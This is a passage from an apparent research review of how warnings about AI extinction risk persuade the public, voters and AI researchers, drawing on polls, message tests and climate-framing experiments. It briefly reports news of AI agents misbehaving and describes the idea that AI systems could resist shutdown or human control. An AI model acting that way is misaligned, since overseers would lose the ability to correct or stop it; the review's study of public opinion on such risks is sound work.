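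Evidence closer to AI also counts against the idea that people turn away from reminders of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction presumably remind people of death too, yet they did better than the existential-risk messages among the same 1,063 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi's participants became more willing to believe in catastrophe after reading about it, whereas a strong defensive reaction should have made them less willing. In Coleman and colleagues' experiments, people who had just read a scenario in which everyone dies seemed to give preventing extinction a higher priority than people who had only estimated its likelihood, although the two groups were in separate studies.

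Trippenbach and colleagues themselves discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*. It showed viewers mass death in a nuclear war, and the researchers think it succeeded in raising public concern. They explain that nuclear war felt real to people in 1983 because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on familiarity. If viewers could face the idea of dying in a nuclear war because they could picture one, then death itself can't be what makes people reject a message about AI.

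### Fear works better with something to do

A much larger and more practical body of evidence covers fear appeals, which are messages that try to change people's behaviour by describing the harm that could come to them. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles covering more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, a small to moderate effect. The effect was fairly consistent, and the researchers found no conditions in which fear appeals reliably backfired.

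They also found that fear appeals worked better when they told people what they could do about the danger. The communication researcher Kim Witte had proposed an explanation in the 1990s. In her model, people who hear a warning first judge how serious the threat is and whether it applies to them. If they are frightened, they then consider whether they can do what the message recommends and whether it would help. If they think both are true, they try to control the danger; otherwise they try to control their fear, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. The later evidence supports only part of this model, because fear appeals without advice also worked to some extent.

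Most of these studies were about health, where a frightened person can usually protect themselves. A smoker can quit, and someone worried about measles can get vaccinated. Nobody can protect themselves from an AI catastrophe like this, and a single signature on a petition makes almost no difference. People warned about AI can therefore easily tell that they are able to act, but not whether acting would help. Campaigners have argued over the same problem with messages about climate doom.

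People don't seem to think extinction is unavoidable, since 92% of Coleman and colleagues' American participants thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. But someone can believe that and still doubt that their own email to a senator would help. A present-lives message could try to address that doubt by naming a bill, explaining how it would make a catastrophe less likely and saying which politician is undecided. Extinction messages may have done badly in these contests partly because they described a huge danger without a matching remedy. To find out, researchers would have to test the same warning with and without a specific action for readers to take.

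British research offers some support for being specific. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* describes dial tests of five policy messages, in which the most persuasive said who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what should happen next. In the Social Change Lab trial, according to the LessWrong post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People need someone to be angry with, and a warning of human extinction gives them nobody to blame unless it also mentions the companies building AI.

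### Worry about other people

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the everyday-harms messages did well because people pay more attention to information that relates to themselves. But people's worries about AI are less self-centred than this suggests, so making the present-lives framing as blunt and personal as "you could die" may help less than the argument would seem to imply.

Clearer Thinking, which studies psychology and decision-making, surveyed 403 Americans in October 2025. In *Study Report*, Travis M. found that 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, while 35% were highly concerned about its effects on their own lives. Of those surveyed, 43% were more worried about society than about themselves, 2.4% were more worried about themselves, and the rest were equally worried about both.

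This pattern suggests that most people who worry about AI aren't thinking of extinction. Anyone who expected AI to kill everybody should be about as concerned for themselves as for society. Participants' ratings of 16 specific worries also suggest this, since the top three were misinformation, scams and the use of AI for authoritarian control. Superintelligence came 13th, although its exact rank means little because the scores in the middle of the list were so close. Its average rating was still above "somewhat concerned".

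Half the participants saw only a one-sentence definition of each worry, while the others also read a longer description with examples. For superintelligence, the short version described an AI that might shape civilisation in ways "potentially harmful to humanity", and the long version ended with a warning that it could mean the end of all life on Earth. Averaged over all 16 worries, the longer descriptions raised concern by 0.14 points on a five-point scale, too little to distinguish from chance. Travis M. concluded that vivid detail doesn't reliably make people more worried. But with only about 200 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a small effect. Hoes and Gilardi needed thousands of participants to detect a change only about twice as large. The published average also doesn't show how the longer description affected concern about superintelligence in particular.

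The results from the 18 messages fit better with concern for others than with concern for oneself. People aged 65 and over responded especially strongly to messages about jobs, although many of them must have retired, and to messages about children, although theirs had grown up. People without children ranked the children theme second. Trippenbach and colleagues also identified a group they call "World Guardians", who are fairly affluent and vote regularly. World Guardians think their own jobs are relatively safe but are almost twice as likely as others to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. The Social Change Lab trial, as the LessWrong post describes it, also found that concern for others moved people to act.

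The successful messages may all describe victims people can easily picture, whether themselves or others. If so, "your children could die" might persuade more people than "you could die" or "countless future people will never live", because it is about someone else but still easy to imagine. The success of the children theme doesn't prove this, since parents worried about chatbots can point to real cases.

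## What happened when AI researchers publicly warned of extinction in 2026, and who was moved?

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

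Advocates had argued about this kind of message since 2022, and now a mass audience had seen one. Both men talked about the deaths of people alive now, and Hubinger added a probability and a time limit. For a healthy 30-year-old, a 10% chance of dying because of AI within ten years would exceed the chance of dying from all other causes combined.

The estimate wasn't new, since Geoffrey Hinton had already given 10–20% and Elon Musk as much as 20%. Axios suggests that people in AI labs can use such a number as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as passengers would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

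This episode can show only what a blunt warning about people alive today does when millions of people see it. It can't show which framing persuades better, because nobody put a warning about the long-term future in front of a comparable audience. The number of views is also a poor guide to how many people saw the warning, because the same person can scroll past a post several times. Many viewers probably lived outside the United States, but pollsters asked most of the questions inside it.

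### What Americans told pollsters afterwards

The polling firm Public First surveyed Americans for Politico on 13–15 September, within days of the warnings. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that only 22% saw a very small risk or none.

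Other pollsters also found widespread worry. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked voters about superintelligence, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), published shortly before the midterm elections, reported that most of these voters opposed building it.

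Pollsters had found high figures before the warnings too, so the warnings may not explain these results. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll from October 2025, most Americans already thought AI was likely to destroy humanity one day (Android Central, 2025). When the magazine The Argument asked voters in early summer 2026 whether extinction was likely, a much smaller share said it was.

| Poll | Date | Sample | Subject of the question | Answer |
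|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | Whether AI is likely to destroy humanity one day | Most said it was |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | About a quarter said it was |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% said moderate or higher |
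| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | Americans | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Bryson Gillette | Late September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |
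| Bryson Gillette | Late September 2026 | Same voters | How much control humans would keep over it | 61% said little or none |

The first two polls came before the warnings and their results differ widely, so the wording or format of the question must matter a lot. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could truthfully tell Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI could "potentially" threaten human survival, and tell The Argument that extinction was unlikely. In the Yahoo poll, 61% also said it was likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. These answers can be consistent, since an AI might not need to be smarter than people to destroy them, but they suggest some people will call almost any outcome likely if a pollster describes it.

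Bryson Gillette's clients may also matter. The firm carried out an earlier survey, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. That doesn't make the 2026 result wrong, but a poll about "superintelligent AI" tends to produce opposition if it doesn't also ask about benefits.

Americans also seem to worry more about people misusing AI than about the danger Hubinger described. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Many of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or governments rather than an AI that nobody can control.

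### The question that stayed the same

YouGov, a polling company, first asked Americans in April 2023 how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It has since repeated the question with almost identical wording, so we can compare the answers to see whether concern rose.

| Date | US adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
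|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Americans were no more worried in spring 2026 than they had been three years earlier, although AI had become far more capable. YouGov (2023) recorded a small drop within the first year, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported a low of 36% at the end of 2024. Perhaps the shock of ChatGPT had worn off by then.

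Concern began recovering well before Coxon resigned. YouGov (2025) found that it rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, and YouGov (2026) found it at 45% the following spring, a further change too small to distinguish from chance. Since concern can rise six points in three months without a famous resignation, a similar rise in autumn 2026 wouldn't prove that Coxon's resignation caused it.

People in these polls also worry about threats other than AI. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70% said the same of nuclear weapons and 62% of an act of God. AI ranked seventh among the nine causes listed.

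### Worry about jobs and data centres came first

Before the warnings appeared, many Americans already disliked AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken around the start of March, 57% said AI's benefits didn't outweigh its downsides and only 26% viewed AI favourably (The Washington Times, 2026). Of everything the poll asked about, only Iran was less popular. In April, Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, described a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters said AI hurt privacy and 56% said it hurt job creation.

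Another YouGov (2026) poll, from February, found that 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that by June, general concern about AI and worry about job losses were rising, and young adults' concern had continued to climb.

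YouGov recorded the sharpest rise in pessimism earlier still, between December 2024 and June 2025, when the share of Americans who thought AI's effects on society would be negative rose from 34% to 47%. It was still 46% in April 2026.

Support for regulation also predated the warnings. In an April YouGov poll, 75% of Americans said AI should be more regulated. Quinnipiac later found that 86% favour independent safety standards, even if they slow development. That finding is useful to campaigners, but it is weak evidence of what Coxon and Hubinger achieved.

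Support for halting AI depended on the options each poll offered. Politico's poll offered a pause or continued development, and 48% chose the pause while 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS also found that people wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. Some people who chose a pause in the Politico poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if offered one.

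Quinnipiac also repeated one question from March. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. This is the clearest before-and-after comparison in these polls, and it is evidence against a general shift in opinion. But it doesn't show whether people became more afraid of extinction, because that fear could have grown a lot without changing what they expected from AI day to day.

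Even if fear of extinction clearly increased, it would be hard to attribute the increase to two researchers' warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown the same week, and Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the call. News outlets also reported AI agents misbehaving. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked its main questions in two waves, the second in June and July, so a third wave could show whether attitudes changed after the summer. Separating the effect of the warnings from that of the other news would require more, such as asking people which of these events they had heard about and comparing their attitudes with what the same people said earlier.

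### Liberals became more worried than conservatives

The biggest change since 2023 has been among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Liberals make up about a quarter of American adults, so their 19-point rise adds only about five points to the national total.

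Two readings three years apart can't show how much of the liberal rise came after the warnings. Other polls suggest that the political divide is recent but began to open before September:

| Date | Question | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% | 78% |
| February–March 2026 | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
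| March–April 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 52% | 48% |
| September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 70% | 60% |

The first row comes from WIOD's *Poll* (2023), the second from YouGov and the third from YouGov's April survey. The last row, from Politico, compares people by their 2024 vote. The rows show which side was more worried each time, but not how fast either side's concern grew, because the questions differ. Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of politics on overall concern about AI in October 2025, though with only 403 participants it could have missed a small one.

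The divide looks wider on how serious the danger is. In late September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The question covered every risk, including unemployment, so views about extinction may explain only part of the gap.

Party loyalty may explain some of it. President Trump dismissed the warnings and argued that slowing down would help China, which gave his supporters a reason to discount them. Months earlier, Democrats were also already more hostile to AI on everyday matters. In Annenberg's first wave, 57% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans opposed local data centres, while 37% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans worried about losing work to AI. People who already resent what AI companies are doing to their town may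 find it easier to believe the companies would also risk their lives.

The most frightened respondents, the 17% who told Politico's pollsters that AI was "almost certain" to be able to destroy humanity, don't fit this pattern, as they were evenly split between Harris and Trump voters. The two groups also differed less over policy than one might expect from Trump's response. Harris voters preferred a pause to continued development by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were closely divided, at 44% to 40%.

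### What worked with conservatives

Conservatives may also have distrusted the messengers. Engagious ran its dial tests shortly before the researchers' warnings, on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In the first round, the conservatives were the ones unmoved by AI executives' warnings.

Coxon and Hubinger weren't chief executives, and Coxon had given up his job, which may have made him more believable. But both spoke as insiders from a company that was weeks from selling shares to the public, possibly at a valuation of $2 trillion. Some commentators took Hubinger's post for marketing. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders believed their own warnings, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products look powerful. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in those leaders.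 Many Americans evidently distrust company bosses but still believe them when they say their product is dangerous.

Engagious' second script, which replaced those warnings with a real incident, worked with all four groups. It moved from problems people already recognised, such as data centres and the loss of privacy, to the incident, and then to future catastrophes. These started with people using AI to do terrible harm or seize control, and ended with AI threatening humanity by itself. The script closed by proposing government action.

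The researchers had expected to need the everyday problems to build trust before mentioning catastrophe, but they unexpectedly needed an example of actual harm as well. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Several compared it to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*, perhaps because the script had mentioned Hollywood.

The specific proposals included government tests for dangerous abilities, a duty to report incidents, a switch to turn off AI in a crisis, tighter export controls on chips and more local say over data centres. Conservatives accepted these grudgingly but preferred them to regulation in general, because they mistrust bureaucracy. Liberals liked them, but some doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government was competent to enforce them.

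Conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips. Some of the conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unrestrained, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement. That gives campaigners an answer to Trump's objection, although a few focus groups can't show how many of his voters would accept it.

Engagious also played a script in favour of rapid AI progress, and participants didn't believe many of its promises about health, food and economic growth. The safety script held up when people heard both sides, which is encouraging for campaigners. But participants were paid to attend and heard the safety case as one complete argument. Most people who saw Coxon's post got a single frightening claim with no build-up, which is closer to the part of the safety script that conservatives had rejected in July.

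The successful script combines the everyday-harms and present-lives framings. None of its stages was about future generations, so its success doesn't show whether mentioning them would have helped or hurt.

### Men, women and age groups

Women are more pessimistic than men about AI in general, but apparently not about extinction. In YouGov's April survey, 50% of women and 40% of men expected AI to have negative effects on society, and 33% of women and 24% of men expected negative effects on their own lives. But 46% of women and 45% of men were concerned that AI would end the human race. Campaigners who hope to reach women through their existing doubts about AI would still have to connect those doubts to extinction.

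Age made little difference either. Extinction concerned 43% of people under 45, 48% of those aged 45 to 64, and 44% of older people. YouGov surveyed only 200 to 300 people in each of its four age groups, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. One larger difference was that 8% of people under 30 weren't worried at all, compared with 20% of those aged 30 to 44.

Familiarity with AI seems to matter more. In 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about it ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, MarketingProfs reported 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 13 points above the average. These figures count against the idea that fear of extinction comes mainly from ignorance. They don't prove that using AI makes people afraid of it, since interest in the technology may have led these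 people to read more about the danger.

### Did concern turn into votes?

Before September, most people who thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity didn't rank it among their top political issues. About a quarter of the voters in The Argument's poll thought extinction was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Even if all of that 6% thought extinction was likely, about three-quarters of the voters who thought so still left AI out of their top two.

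The magazine's staff discussed what might change this. Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis. A colleague cited abortion, where polls gave little hint of how badly Republicans would suffer in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The September warnings were alarming, but nobody lost anything because of them, so they may not have been a crisis of that kind. The poll was taken three months before the warnings, and AI may have risen in voters' rankings since.

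In an AP-NORC poll that the Associated Press reported in October, about eight in ten American adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Only about half gave that answer for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China, the two main arguments for faster development. One truck driver told the reporters that his chief worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

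These answers don't show how important AI is to people compared with healthcare or the cost of living, because people can call every item on a list very important. For AI to affect an election, voters also need to see a difference between the candidates on the issue. The same poll found that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party had an advantage on it. A voter frightened by Coxon's post might have had no obvious way to act on that fear when voting.

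All of these polls were taken before the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, so they can't show how anyone voted. Mousicos suggested that fears about AI could steer the result, but the 58% of voters who opposed superintelligence might have cared much more about other issues. Better evidence would come from exit polls that list AI among other issues, or from comparing similar districts where only one candidate campaigned on the danger of extinction. If AI did decide any races, data centres are a more likely reason than extinction, because they were already prominent in major contests by early October.

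## What persuades AI researchers, students and people who might work on the problem?

Voters can influence AI companies mainly through governments, but an AI researcher can refuse a project, start a new one or change jobs. Advocates also ask more of researchers and students than of the public, because a career is a much bigger commitment than a signature. These audiences are hard to study because they are small and most of their members ignore surveys. The existing studies of them didn't compare a message about people alive today with one about humanity's long-term future, so the evidence about framing is indirect.

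### What researchers already worry about

Few AI researchers name existential risk as their main worry. In summer 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers who had recently published AI papers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Of the 3,718 who answered, 3.4% named existential risk. More named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or jobs (7.1%). Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and industry.

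But respondents could give only one worry, so their answers don't show how many researchers take extinction seriously. In a 2023 survey that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* uses as a benchmark, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such surveys treat researchers as forecasters and hide their uncertainty. Still, the 5% median suggests that many researchers, like much of the public, take the danger seriously without ranking it first.

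Researchers' worries also vary with whether they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. O'Donovan and colleagues found that about 5% of those who thought AGI was inevitable worried most about existential risk or control, compared with 1% of those who didn't. But the first group was also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. An advocate who convinces a researcher that powerful AI is coming may therefore make that researcher want to speed it up, which is close to what MacAskill feared.

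### Do sceptics know the arguments?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine-learning experience, about two-thirds of them academics. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that people could always switch it off and that the danger was overstated. The rest saw future AI as an agent that might resist control. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were overstated.

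Many respondents didn't know the basic ideas behind the warnings. Some 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek certain things, such as avoiding shutdown. Scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, was unfamiliar to 58%. Of those who knew it fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

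Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. That's plausible, but worried people are also more likely to read about the subject. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also fairly weak, at −0.23. About a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey. They would already know the terms and be worried, which could account for part of the correlation.

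Safety researchers' isolation may help explain why others don't know their ideas. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community that trains, funds and publishes its own people, largely apart from the rest of the field. A machine-learning academic could easily have missed the arguments rather than rejected them.

Field also randomly assigned people to read a short piece by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about several technologies, a vivid account of AI in the near future, or a news story that didn't mention AGI. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 per reading, so the study could probably have detected only a large effect. When asked what was wrong with their reading, one person complained of naive extrapolation from a graph and another of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

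### Readings that researchers like

By the end of 2022, advocates had some evidence that their favourite introductions to AI risk didn't suit machine-learning researchers. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022), about 28 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences rated eight readings and talks on how much they liked them, agreed with them and learned from them. *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, came first. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last, just below Ajeya Cotra's essay on why AI might be hard to align with human aims, though effective altruists tended to like both. The researchers said they wanted to hear from other AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and they disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

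The researchers may have disliked the conclusion of the less popular readings rather than the style, so the result doesn't show that advocates should make the same case more technically. Commenters under Gates and Burns' post on LessWrong pointed out that the readings didn't make the same case. Steinhardt's posts barely mentioned alignment and made no explicit claim about existential risk, while the two least popular items were probably the most direct about it. One commenter expected a typical reader of Steinhardt's posts to carry on with their career unaffected.

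The authors' names were also visible, so reputation may have affected the ratings. Gates, who had given the talk that came second, was also paying the participants. The study didn't measure whether anyone had changed their mind, which is an important omission.

AI Impacts, which also ran the 2023 survey of researchers, found that people can call an argument compelling without being persuaded by it. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, it showed members of the American public either one of the explanations of how AI could threaten humanity from its *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, or a control argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production. The control ranked third out of 11 for being compelling, but third from last for raising people's estimates of the danger. On average, the real arguments raised those estimates by only about 1.3 percentage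 points.

Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control did best. The argument that experts are worried did worst, although campaigners often use it. A commenter suggested this was because the argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, while participants' initial estimates averaged 24%.

In an early round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 then lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. These participants were members of the public, but experts might react the same way, because they can think of counterarguments for themselves.

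### Something to work on

Conversation may work better than reading. In early 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, presented arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous, and discussed their objections. About half later said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs (Gates, 2023, *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*). After five or six months, 15% reported doing something new at work because of it. The researchers were answering the person who had tried to persuade them, and there was no comparison group, so the true effect was probably smaller.

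None of the people who did something new had said in the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment. If researchers predict their own behaviour this badly, surveys asking whether a message would make them change careers are of little use.

When Gates asked researchers whether they would work on alignment, they wanted to know which projects were close to their research and skills. Gates concluded that advocates should offer concrete problems rather than general philosophical ideas. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports similarly practical interests, with academics more interested in reading lists, overviews and project ideas, and people in industry more interested in jobs, internships and fellowships.

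Technical detail therefore seems to matter more to experts than who would be harmed, though nobody has tested this by giving them the same technical case with different victims. One reason to expect it is that someone who believes people can always switch AI off has no cause to worry about harm from it, whether to people alive today or to future generations.

Whether a warning speaks of people alive today or of humanity's long-term future could matter more to researchers who accept the danger but expect it late. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. A 50-year-old who expects AGI in 60 years has little to fear personally, so an advocate would have to talk about descendants or the long-term future. But AI has advanced so quickly since the survey that far fewer researchers could reasonably agree today.

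### An evening at Harvard

The Harvard survey in March 2026 measured how a present-lives argument affected people who came to hear it. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

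Of roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and six lowered it. Kestin and Soares found that newcomers moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
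| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The experts had probably heard Soares's arguments before, which would explain why their estimates stayed about the same. They weren't simply more worried to begin with, since the four groups had started with similar estimates. Only two of the ten experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to show that the talk made experts less worried. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, so some people may have rated their earlier knowledge lower because they had just learned so much.

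People who spend an evening at a talk with this title aren't typical. Their average estimate at the start was about three times that of the AI researchers in 2023, although the assumption that nobody would restrain the companies may have pushed it up. A sceptical audience might have reacted quite differently, though self-selection doesn't explain why estimates rose during the evening. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the reported rise is too large.

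Without a control group, we also can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being asked the same question twice, with an obvious hint in between about which answer the speaker wanted. Anonymous polling reduces the pressure to please him but doesn't remove it. Soares also co-wrote the book and the study, so he had a stake in the result, and a repeat run by someone without one would be more credible.

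The event provides little evidence about students, since only four undergraduates completed both surveys. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with about 40% of the 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

Ten years earlier, Scott Alexander had run a larger and better-controlled test on his blog, Slate Star Codex. In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, about 3,000 readers got one of four essays about AI risk or an unrelated essay, depending on the last digit of their birth date. Concern rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. One reader objected that people could tell which essays were meant to persuade them and might have reported more concern out of politeness. The four AI essays differed in length and style, but Alexander found no significant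 difference between their effects. Changing only who the victims are might make even less difference, at least to readers like these, most of whom already knew the debate well.

### Who does each argument attract?

A pitch can also affect who joins. The *EA Survey*, which asks effective altruists about their views, found four attitudes that predicted support for longtermist causes: caring about the long-term future, accepting long shots with a very large payoff, being neutral about risk, and taking the interests of digital minds seriously. A long-future pitch probably appeals most to people who already think this way. They may be well suited to working on unlikely disasters, but many good engineers don't share these attitudes.

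People who work on AI safety differ from effective altruists in more than their technical training. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) compared about 125 alignment researchers with 250 effective altruists who worked on other things. The alignment researchers put less weight on compassion and more on liberty. Men outnumbered women among them by nearly nine to one, compared with two to one among the effective altruists. Every researcher interviewed for Nonlinear's *How to become an AI safety researcher* had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Appeals to humanitarian feeling, whether for present or future people, may therefore work less well on likely recruits than on effective altruists.

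Even effective altruists are less committed to longtermism than their reputation suggests. Only about a quarter of those AE Studio surveyed agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, though they expected over 40% of their peers to agree. AE Studio called their views "lukewarm", but how lukewarm they seem depends on the question asked. Respondents to the EA Survey gave 39% of their hypothetical resources to AI and other existential risks, more than they gave to global health.

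Warnings about people alive today also attract some people more than others, since they work best on those who expect powerful AI soon. Those people may be in too much of a hurry for some kinds of work. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone expecting AGI within two years might feel there was no time to write papers. But papers are one of the main ways to reach machine-learning academics who don't yet know the arguments.

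Surveys of people already in the field can't show which pitch recruits better, because they miss the people who were put off. In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people whom it and its advisers considered promising for longtermist work. It mostly chose people who knew effective altruist ideas or had close ties to the community. Zabel suspected, in her memo on recruitment, that the philosophy was driving some people away, and such a sample leaves them out.

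The survey did show that recruitment is slow. On average, respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, and it often took them two to four years to become involved enough for an adviser to recommend them. If that still holds, many people who first took AI risk seriously because of the September 2026 warnings won't become visible in the field until 2028 or later.

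## What did climate campaigns learn about appeals to future generations?

Climate researchers have tested appeals to future generations on far larger samples than anyone has used for AI. These appeals tend to raise support for climate policies by a few percentage points, but they affect whether people give money or effort much less consistently. Most of the appeals are about children who are already alive or the adults they will become, so the results are better evidence about the descendants framing than about the long-future framing.

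### Eleven exercises in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment, which compared 11 short exercises proposed by behavioural scientists around the world. The researchers randomly gave each of 59,440 people in 63 countries either one of the exercises or, as a control, a passage from *Great Expectations*.

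Three of the 11 exercises resemble ways of warning about AI. One used the descendants framing: participants thought of a child under five, imagined that child in about 2055 as a 30-year-old with a family, and wrote the family a letter about what they had done to leave a habitable planet. Another, the closest of the 11 to the present-lives framing, was meant to make climate change feel near. Participants read about two recent disasters in their own part of the world, then wrote about how climate change would affect them, their friends and family, and their community, as if it were happening today. The third presented scientific facts about the damage in a "doom and gloom" style.

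Which exercise did best depended on what the researchers measured:

| Outcome | Most effective exercise | Difference from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change, from 0 to 100 | Making it feel near | +2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies, from 0 to 100 | Letter to a future generation | +2.6 points |
| Willingness to share a post about eating less meat and dairy | Doom message | +12.1 percentage points |
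| Pages completed in a tree-planting task, from 0 to 8 | None | No exercise beat the control |

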